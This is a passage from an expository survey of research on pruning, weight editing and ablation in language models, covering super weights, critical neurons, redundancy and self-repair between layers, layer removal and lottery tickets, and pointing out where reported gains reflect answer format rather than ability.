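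Ordinary fine-tuning did much better than pruning where the researchers report it. They adjusted all the weights of Llama-2 on the full training sets of 9,430 to 393,000 examples. Removing neurons achieved 61% of the fine-tuning gain on SST2, 42% on BoolQ and 2% on NLI. The claim that pruning beats earlier ways of adapting a model refers to steering, which changes a model's internal values while it runs. The best steering method scored 48.2% on MMLU and 76.3% on BoolQ, somewhat below pruning, but did slightly better than pruning on NLI. On COPA questions in eight other languages, steering beat pruning in six and tied in two, although it used far more labelled examples.

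In all of these tests, the model chooses from a short list of possible answers. None requires it to write out a solution, where a small disturbance can accumulate over hundreds of tokens.

### Better answers or easier ones to mark

When a model writes out a solution, a program has to find the final answer in the text before grading it. Removing parameters can therefore raise the score by changing the form of the answer.

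In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) tried to damage a model's arithmetic. They computed Wanda scores on GSM8K's grade-school word problems and on unrelated text, then selected weights that ranked near the top for mathematics but not for the other text. Zeroing these weights should hurt mathematics most, and it usually did. But zeroing about 16,000 such weights in Qwen3-4B, out of four billion, raised its score on English word problems.

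They marked the same 200 problems in two ways. The strict method accepts an answer only in the required form, "The answer is" followed by the number. The flexible one searches the text for a number. Converted from the relative changes that they published, the average accuracies over three runs were:

| Model | Strict marking | Flexible marking |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 73.5% | 81.5% |
| Weights removed, reading comprehension as the unrelated text | 87.7% | 85.3% |
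| Weights removed, MMLU questions as the unrelated text | 80.0% | 70.7% |

When reading comprehension was the contrast task, the removal raised the strict score by 28 problems out of 200 and the flexible score by about eight. With MMLU instead, the strict score also rose but the flexible score fell by more than ten points, so the strict score alone would make both removals look like improvements.

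Shomali and colleagues read some of the answers and found that the pruned model followed the eight worked examples in the prompt more closely, while the dense model used its own style. The dense model's longer solutions were also more likely to reach the length limit (150 tokens for English). Some arithmetic errors disappeared too, but the researchers attributed most of the gain to format and length.

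The gain also depended on how many weights were removed. With the same selection method and reading comprehension as the contrast, removing a tenth as many weights lowered the strict score by 22%. Removing ten times as many raised the strict score by 1% but lowered the flexible score by 16%. In Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest removal raised both scores by 9% to 10%, a gain of only six or seven problems.

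### Matching the notation

*Scalpel and Brush* separates form from ability more cleanly, because the researchers checked the mathematics independently of the BLEU score. They gave an AI agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash access to the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and asked it to raise the model's BLEU score on second-order differential equations by changing at most 131,072 weights. The agent gave these weights new values instead of removing them.

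The agent succeeded in three separate runs. BLEU rose from 0.46 to between 0.57 and 0.61 on 119 test equations, and from 0.36 to between 0.64 and 0.89 on simpler equations with polynomials. The share of second-order equations solved correctly was 81% before the edits and 76%, 82% and 83% after the three edits.

BLEU rose because the model began to write formulas the way the reference answers do. For example, the references always put subscripts and exponents in braces, which the dense model often left out. After one edit that changed only 3,072 weights, 28 of the 50 polynomial answers in the development set matched the reference word for word.

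The researchers also tested two kinds of random edits of the same size. One changed random columns in the same layers, and the other changed the agent's columns in a random direction. Neither moved BLEU by as much as 0.01 on any type of equation, so the gain depended on the direction the agent found. Prompting the model to use the reference notation did not raise BLEU, and it reduced the share of correct solutions on the test set from 80% to between 72% and 74%.

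Making one of the edits 1.5 times as strong kept BLEU on the second-order development problems at 0.54, above its original 0.46, but the share of these problems the model solved correctly fell from 88% to 40%.

The same team also gave the agent a task where format could not explain the gain. The model had to sort short Reddit comments into seven emotions. Before any edit, only 39% of its answers were one of the seven labels, and its accuracy was below the 14% that guessing would achieve. The researchers measured macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding each emotion without overusing its label and averages over the seven. These are the results on 490 test comments:

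| Version | Macro-F1 | Accuracy | Answers that are a valid label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.100 | 8.4% | 39% |
| Edit that only forces a valid label | 0.101 | 16.7% | 100% |
| Edit with random directions | 0.103 | 16.9% | 97% |
| The agent's three edits | 0.396–0.451 | 39.4–45.3% | 100% |
| Standard regression, no agent | 0.424 | 42.0% | 99% |

Forcing the model to answer with a label fixed the format but did not change macro-F1. The agent's edits quadrupled macro-F1, and the gain held on a second set of unseen comments. This improvement came from adding something to the model. In two of the runs, the agent used labelled comments to train a simple classifier on the model's internal values, then wrote it into the weights that produce the output scores. An ordinary regression written into the same weights did about as well. No deletion in the study produced a comparable gain.

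### An edit that stopped a model repeating itself

In a better-known edit, described in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on MATH500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

The small model tended to get stuck in loops, as its developers warn in the documentation. Astra found a direction in the model's internal values associated with repetition and subtracted it from 131,072 weights in two layers. Franzen (2026), in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*, quotes results showing that the share of MATH500 answers that reached the token limit fell from 93.0% to 33.1%. Accuracy on an instruction-following test also rose from 21.0% to 62.3%, as one would expect if loops had been spoiling all kinds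 of answers.

Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, points out that the edit stops the model from looping but adds no mathematical ability, which Takehi and colleagues acknowledge. Their control supports this. Gemma 3 270M rarely loops, and Astra's attempts to improve it raised its score from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Maier also notes that Takehi and colleagues did not compare the edit with simpler ways of stopping loops, such as changing the settings for choosing the next token. They also did not try random edits of the same size.

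Later work makes the edit look less unusual. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that it is equivalent to steering the internal values along a fixed direction, by an amount that depends on their current values. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) reports that a standard optimization program can find a comparable edit that changes far fewer weights.

Sato (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology*, measured how much of the gain from such edits comes from better calculation. Claude Opus 5.5 edited the same small Qwen model, and Sato compared four edited versions with the original on 50 biology problems, three times each. Across these 600 comparisons, answers with a correct value rose from 64 to 100. In 64 comparisons only the edited model was right. In 36 of those, the original had already computed the correct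 value but had not submitted it properly, and in 13 the edited model corrected the calculation itself. At least some of the gain therefore came from better calculation, but more came from properly submitting values that the original model had already computed.

### What the other tasks lose

LASER's small rise in perplexity is an average over all kinds of text, so it does not show which abilities got worse. Ali and colleagues report each pruned model's accuracy only on the task they pruned it for, so a model that gained 7 points on yes-or-no questions may have lost more than that on other tasks.

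Shomali and colleagues also tested a second task, reading comprehension. Removing the 16,000 weights lowered accuracy on it by 0.7% of its original value, or about a third of a percentage point. But they had used reading comprehension to decide which weights to spare, so it was the task least likely to suffer, and the small loss is weak evidence about other abilities.

The pruning experiments in *Scalpel and Brush* show larger trade-offs. Removing 20% of the feedforward neurons in every layer, chosen by Wanda score, raised BLEU on the polynomial equations from 0.36 to 0.41, while the share solved correctly fell from 92% to 90%. On the second-order equations, that share fell from 88% to 44%.

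Pruning can also damage performance on the very task it is meant to protect. For the emotion task, the agent looked for the largest removal that would preserve macro-F1, counting the most probable of the seven labels as the model's answer. One run removed 21% of the feedforward neurons. The pruned model's macro-F1 on the test comments was 0.198, against 0.179 for the original, a difference within the margin of error. But when the models wrote their own answers, the pruned model named one of the seven emotions in only 2% of cases, compared with 39% for the original.

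## How unequal and how redundant the parts of a network are

Removing one particular attention head left Qwen2.5-7B able to solve hardly any algebra problems, but when researchers have removed single heads from language models, the score has usually changed little or not at all. A part whose removal has little effect may be useless, or other parts may be able to do its job equally well, in which case removing all of them would hurt performance.

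### Measuring concentration

To measure how unequally the parts of a network contribute, researchers give each part an importance, usually its removal effect or a score that estimates it. The simplest measure of concentration is the share of the total that the top few parts hold. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, takes every part into account. With n importances sorted from smallest to largest as x₁ to xₙ, it is

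G = Σᵢ (2i − n − 1)xᵢ / (n · Σᵢ xᵢ)

It is 0 when all parts are equally important. When one part holds everything it is (n − 1)/n, which is close to 1 in a large network. Here are three imaginary networks with ten heads each:

| Importance of the heads | Share of the top head | Share of the top five | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads at 10 | 10% | 50% | 0 |
| Five heads at 20, five at 0 | 20% | 100% | 0.50 |
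| One head at 91, nine at 1 | 91% | 95% | 0.81 |

The measures can rank networks differently. The network with five useless heads is the most concentrated when judged by its top five heads, but the network with a dominant head has a higher Gini coefficient.

Neither measure works well when some parts harm performance. Removal effects of +6, +5 and −9 add up to 2, so the most useful part would account for 300% of the total. Taking absolute values avoids this, but then a very harmful part counts as a very important one. The result also depends on the loss. In Mishra's distilled models, for example, a single head held nearly all the importance when the loss covered only the answer tokens.

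### One weight out of seven billion

The most extreme inequality researchers have found is in single weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight of Llama-7B to zero and the model began to produce gibberish. For comparison, they kept that weight and removed 7,000 of the model's other largest weights, including some that were larger.

| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
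|---|---|---|
| Dense | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| One "super weight" removed | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed, its large activation restored | 50.09% | 721 |

Removing the single weight raised the loss by 5.36, while removing the 7,000 others raised it by 0.07. The model's remaining accuracy came mostly from guessing. It scored 59.9% on a test with two options per question, where guessing would score about 50%, and its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

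Yu and colleagues traced the damage through the network:

1. In an early layer (layer 2 in Llama-7B), one feedforward neuron produces an unusually large value.
2. The super weight connects this neuron to one entry of the running total that passes through all the layers. It amplifies the value further, so that entry becomes enormous.
3. Later layers only add to the running total, so the enormous value stays in the same place, at the same size, up to the end of the model.
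4. The effect on the output is to make very common words and punctuation less likely.

Removing the super weight shrank the large value by 75%. The model then made "the" about twice as likely as usual, a full stop about five times as likely and a comma about ten times as likely. Given the text "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

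The enormous value is the same for every prompt, so it can't carry information about any particular one. It works more like a fixed offset that every later layer was trained to expect, and those layers presumably fail without it because their inputs are unlike anything they saw in training. This doesn't mean that Llama-7B stores its knowledge of English in one number. Restoring the value by hand recovered about 43% of the lost accuracy, so the missing offset is only part of the explanation.

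Importance scores based on magnitude alone can miss a super weight, because it isn't the largest weight. Wanda also counts the size of each weight's input, which is very large for a super weight, so it should rank a super weight near the top.

Yu and colleagues found between one and six super weights in each model they examined, always in the output matrix of an early feedforward network. They also tried multiplying these weights by factors of up to three. Some factor improved accuracy slightly in models of several sizes, but they call the gain minuscule and chose the best factor using the test scores themselves.

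In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal in five models at the published positions, and all five collapsed. Zeroing two weights in OLMo-1B raised its perplexity from 13 to 47,951. In OLMo-7B, perplexity rose to 42,024, yet accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. Choosing among four given answers is evidently much easier for a damaged model than predicting text.

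Subramanian and colleagues then zeroed the two largest weights in five other models, with little effect. The test can't support their conclusion that super weights are not universal, because the largest weights may have been the wrong ones to remove. Yu and colleagues had located super weights by looking for spikes in the values passing through the network. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the five models, accuracy rose from 74.49% to 74.92%. Subramanian and colleagues suggest that the removed weights may have been slightly harmful, but the gain is ten questions out of 2,376, about half the sampling error of the score.

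Another of their experiments shows that an important weight isn't necessarily a good one to train. They trained between 100 and 8,192 of the largest weights in the OLMo models and froze everything else, and accuracy fell to about 25%, which is what guessing would give. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix instead raised OLMo-1B's accuracy from 60.65% to 64.18%, though they ran this control only once. (They call all of the largest weights super weights, which is a much looser use of the term.)

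Larger parts, such as neurons and experts, can be critical too. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for the neurons whose removal does the most damage. They added noise to the input, ranked neurons by how much their values changed, and switched them off in that order until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. This took three neurons in several models, seven in Llama-3.3-70B and 28 in a distilled Qwen model with 32 billion weights. They followed a fixed order, so a smaller set might have been enough. Most of these neurons were in the same kind of matrix as the super weights, so the two groups of researchers may be partly studying the same thing. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) describes a very small number of experts whose removal does serious damage, especially to mathematical reasoning.

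### The most and the least specialized neurons

A super weight is needed for everything the model does. A different kind of inequality would be a group of neurons that matter for one task and not for others. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, looked for such neurons in four Qwen2.5 models, two specialized in mathematics and two in programming. They ran 800 prompts from the model's own specialty through it, along with prompts from two unrelated tasks, reading comprehension and everyday conversation. Each feedforward neuron then got the score

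S = (average activity on the specialty − average activity on the unrelated tasks) / standard deviation

Researchers removed neurons from every layer of a specialized model in three ways: lowest scores first, at random, and highest scores first. Removing the highest-scoring 5% nearly destroyed the model's ability at its specialty, and removing 10% destroyed it completely. Its answers on unrelated tasks stayed relatively similar to the unpruned model's, so it had not broken down generally, as models do when they lose a super weight.

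Removing the lowest-scoring neurons first did much less damage. These are the accuracies on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval):

| Model | Dense | 10% removed | 20% removed | 35% removed | 35% removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion weights | 94.5% | 92.2% | 85.7% | 57.9% | 73.8% |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 84.0% | 82.1% | 68.9% | 22.4% | 51.3% |
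| Programming, 7 billion | 85.4% | 79.3% | 65.9% | 43.3% | 68.3% |
| Programming, 1.5 billion | 62.8% | 45.1% | 32.9% | 6.7% | 31.1% |

Siam and colleagues write that removing 30% to 35% of the less critical neurons still preserves significant performance, but this held only for the larger models, which kept more than half of their accuracy. At 35%, the smaller mathematics model lost 73% of its accuracy and the smaller programming model lost 89%. Retraining recovered 43% to 59% of the lost accuracy, but no pruned model matched its unpruned version at any pruning level.

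The specialized neurons in the top 10% are necessary for the model's mathematical ability but not sufficient. The models with 35% of their neurons removed still had all of these neurons, yet the smaller mathematics model fell from 84% to 22%. Much of that ability therefore also depends on neurons that respond just as strongly to ordinary conversation.

The score can't identify those neurons because it measures the difference in activity and ignores how active a neuron is overall. Siam and colleagues give the example of a neuron with an activity of 0.5 on the specialty and 0.8 elsewhere, which can get the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.4. As a result, removing only the 5% of neurons that looked least relevant to programming lowered the smaller programming model's accuracy by 15 points.

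Selective removal beat random removal at every level, for two different random draws, so the score carries some information. But all the accuracies come from single runs, and the programming test has only 164 problems. Part of the loss also comes from models failing to stop generating text. With 30% of its neurons removed, the larger mathematics model got stuck in a loop on 99.7% of its answers, but it still scored 68.7% because it usually gave the right answer before the loop began.

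### Interaction between parts

Every importance score discussed so far, except the Shapley value, treats parts one at a time. Write Δ(i) for the rise in loss when someone removes part i alone, and Δ(i, j) for the rise when both i and j are gone. The interaction between them is

I(i, j) = Δ(i, j) − Δ(i) − Δ(j)

The interaction is positive when removing both parts harms performance more than the sum of the effects of removing each alone, as happens when the parts are redundant, and negative when it harms performance less, as happens when their effects cancel. In the two-weight network from the theory section, the interaction is the cross term of +1.5.

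As an example of redundancy, take a network whose output is the larger of two signals, a and b. Both equal 1, the correct output is 1, and the loss is the squared error. Removing either signal alone leaves the output at 1, so each has a removal effect of zero. Removing both gives an output of 0 and a loss of 1. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two individual effects, 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so it accounts for the whole joint effect. With ten copies of the signal, removing any nine would not raise the loss, and only removing the tenth would show that the signal mattered.

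Two weights can also cancel each other. Suppose an input of 1 enters a sum twice, with weights of +5 and −5, and the correct output is 0. Removing either weight shifts the output by 5 and raises the squared-error loss by 25. Removing both leaves the output at 0, so the interaction, which is the joint increase in loss minus the two individual increases, is 0 − 25 − 25 = −50. Scored one at a time, both weights would seem very important, yet the network works equally well with both removed.

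The effect of removing a part, whether small or large, therefore doesn't show whether the network needs it. This also makes the measures of concentration unreliable. In the redundant network, removing any single part has no effect, so each part's share of the total is undefined (zero divided by zero). In the cancelling network, two unnecessary weights account for the entire total.

Trained networks show both signs of this problem. In Mishra's audit, adding up the effects of removing 100 neurons one at a time usually predicted a gain where removing the whole group did harm. Qin and colleagues asked a DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights for the capital of France and switched off three critical neurons one after another. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 with one neuron off, 0.46 with two and 0.000005 with all three, and the loss on that token rose from 0.30 to 0.78 to 12.2. This looks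 like redundancy, although the sequence alone can't rule out that switching off only the third neuron would have caused the collapse.

Researchers can rarely measure all the interactions. A model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads and about 178 million groups of three, so they have mostly studied joint effects in whole layers.

### Layers that make up for a missing one

Two parts of a network can be redundant without doing the same job all the time. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that some parts of a language model take over only when another part is missing. They studied a 7-billion-weight model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts in which it had to complete a fact.

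"The Hydra Effect" measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the most probable next token. The total effect is how much that score drops when the layer's output is replaced with its output on a different prompt. In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removing a layer takes away its direct contribution and also disturbs every later layer.

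Later layers partly compensated for the removal. In one example, after the researchers disabled attention layer 18, the contribution of attention layer 20 grew substantially. For layers in the middle of the network, the changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that adds 5 to the score of the right word lowers that score by only about 1.5.

Some of that recovery comes from weaker suppression rather than replacement. Late feedforward layers in this model tend to lower the score of the most probable token, and they lower it less when the attention layers have raised it less. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a toy model in which an output y is a signal x plus a response f. In self-repair, f is zero when x is present and supplies the missing value when x is absent. In erasure, f is always −x. Removing x leaves y unchanged in both cases,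 but f replaces x only in self-repair. In the earlier layers, most of the recovery came from attention layers. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of it came from the feedforward layers lowering the score less.

Dropout can't fully explain such backups, because this model was trained without it. It had been proposed as an explanation since it would force a network to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally break parts of the network by accident, with a similar effect.

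Their results make it harder to say where a function is located, because one layer performed it in the intact model and another performed it when the first was ablated. The researchers warn against treating a weak ablation effect as a sign that a part is unimportant, and suggest that more important parts are more likely to have backups. The evidence comes from one model and one kind of task, and the 70% refers to a single token's score, not the model's accuracy.

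Layers also partly cancel each other in intact networks. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighboring layers add to the running total, over about 100,000 tokens of text. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, neighboring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2. If both additions are equally long, this means that each layer undoes about a fifth of what the previous layer added. The pattern was absent between layers further apart, and in GPT-2 and the Phi models.

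The models learn this correction during training. In OLMo 7B there was no consistent sign of it after 5% of training, but it appeared at 21% and then grew stronger. When Patrawala and colleagues changed the size of one layer's addition, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The correction therefore shrinks along with the addition it corrects, unlike the weights of +5 and −5, where removing one leaves the other at full strength. Removing one layer of a pair should do less damage than it would if the cancellation were fixed.

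They interpret the pattern as one layer adding several candidate features and the next removing the unsuitable ones. If so, the correction is useful, and deleting both layers would lose the features that survive it. Low similarity between neighboring layers therefore doesn't by itself show that the pair is expendable, which would have to be tested by removing both and measuring the loss.

### Removing the deeper half of a model

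Removing many layers at once is a more direct test of redundancy. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* with models of 2.7 to 70 billion weights. They looked for a block of consecutive layers whose input and output point in nearly the same direction, deleted it, and connected the layers on either side. Then they briefly retrained the model, a step they call healing, on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

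Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, hardly changed at first as layers were removed, then dropped suddenly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing 45% to 55% of the layers in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. Neighboring layers were more alike in the deeper part of the network, and deleting layers from the end, except for the last one, worked almost as well as choosing which to delete by similarity.

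The ten copies of one signal would produce a flat stretch followed by a sudden drop. But multiple-choice accuracy could also behave this way without any redundancy, because an answer stays correct as long as the right option has the highest score, however small its lead. The loss on web text gives some support to the second explanation. It rose smoothly as Gromov and colleagues removed more layers, with no jump where the accuracy collapsed, so the model was getting slightly worse even while its accuracy stayed flat.

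Their method of choosing layers also has a weakness. Suppose the running total has length 100 and a layer adds a piece of length 5 at a right angle to it. The direction changes by only about 3 degrees, but the layer is still essential if later layers read the answer from that piece.

Gromov and colleagues suggest that training may make poor use of the deeper layers, or that the shallow layers may hold most of the knowledge these questions require. Removing any number of layers hurt performance on grade-school mathematics and on sentence completion (HellaSwag). They therefore think that deeper layers matter less for stored facts and more for computations such as mathematical reasoning. They also considered another explanation, that small errors accumulate over long answers, but found that accuracy on question-answering tests held up even when the model had to write many tokens.

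Later work gives qualified support to the idea that layers at different depths matter for different tasks. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that shallow layers matter most for predicting text and retrieving information, while the middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and generating text. It also reports that this pattern depends strongly on the model and the measure used.

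Healing trains the surviving layers, which may learn to do some of the work of the deleted ones. Flat accuracy after healing therefore shows that a smaller model can answer the questions, but not how much the deleted layers contributed to the dense model.

### Choosing layers by their pairwise interactions

If interactions matter, a method that takes them into account should choose better sets of layers to delete. *Block removal for large language models through constrained binary optimization* (2026), from the company Multiverse Computing, tries to do this. Let sᵢ be 1 if layer i is deleted and 0 if it stays. The method looks for the choice that minimizes an estimate of the form

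Σᵢ aᵢsᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ bᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ

with a fixed number of deletions. Each aᵢ estimates the effect of deleting one layer and each bᵢⱼ estimates an interaction. The coefficients come from the second derivatives of the loss with respect to a switch on each layer, much like the switches that Mozer and Smolensky put on neurons. Physicists use the same kind of formula for magnets in which some pairs of atoms tend to line up and others tend to oppose each other, so the researchers could borrow existing methods for finding good solutions.

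There are about 10²³ ways to delete 40 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, but the formula needs only 80 coefficients for single layers and 3,160 for pairs.

With half of that model's layers removed, the researchers report that their method scored almost 23 points higher on MMLU than other layer-removal methods. With fewer layers removed, it was only about as good as the others. This fits the idea that interactions between deleted layers accumulate, since four deleted layers form six pairs and 40 form 780. But Gromov and colleagues saw Llama-2 models drop to the accuracy of random guessing when about half the layers were removed, and near such a threshold a slightly better choice of layers could produce a very large gap in scores.

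Multiverse Computing has a commercial interest in compression, and its researchers ran the comparisons themselves. Beating other methods doesn't show that the pairwise terms are responsible, which would require comparing the method with a version in which every bᵢⱼ is zero. The formula is only an approximation, because it ignores interactions among three or more layers and extrapolates from tiny changes in the switches to complete removal.

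### Lottery tickets

The experiments so far remove parts from a trained network and ask what it can still do. Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin asked a different question in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018), which is whether the removed weights were ever needed for training. Their procedure was:

1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network and delete the smallest weights.
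3. Set each surviving weight back to its saved starting value.
4. Train the small network alone, with the deleted weights fixed at zero.

Frankle and Carbin trained networks on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Inside them they found small networks, often with less than 10% to 20% of the original weights, that trained at least as fast as the dense network and reached a similar accuracy. They called these small networks winning tickets. When they gave a ticket new random starting values, it learned more slowly and reached a lower accuracy. They therefore proposed that a large network succeeds because it contains a few small networks that happen to have good starting values, just as someone who buys many lottery tickets is more likely to hold a winning one.

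On this account, much of what makes a trained network work was already present in a small share of its weights before training. The evidence that these starting values matter is mixed. *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning* found that, with a well-chosen learning rate, the original starting values had no advantage over new random ones. He et al., who found sparse double descent in networks trained on wrong labels, also report cases where a network with new starting values beat the supposed winning ticket.

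The pattern of connections in a reinitialized ticket still contains information about the task, though, because training a dense network on the data determined which connections to keep. The objection therefore weakens the claim about lucky starting values more than the claim that a small part of the network is enough. A simpler reading is that the small networks were large enough for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and that many networks of that size would have worked if trained well.

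Testing the lottery ticket hypothesis on a large language model would require training it from the beginning several times. Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2023 study of pretrained transformers by Jaiswal and colleagues that needed less computation. Jaiswal and colleagues could delete 30% to 50% of the weights without retraining before performance fell sharply. Within that range, deleting the smallest weights worked as well as lottery ticket methods, which need much more computation.
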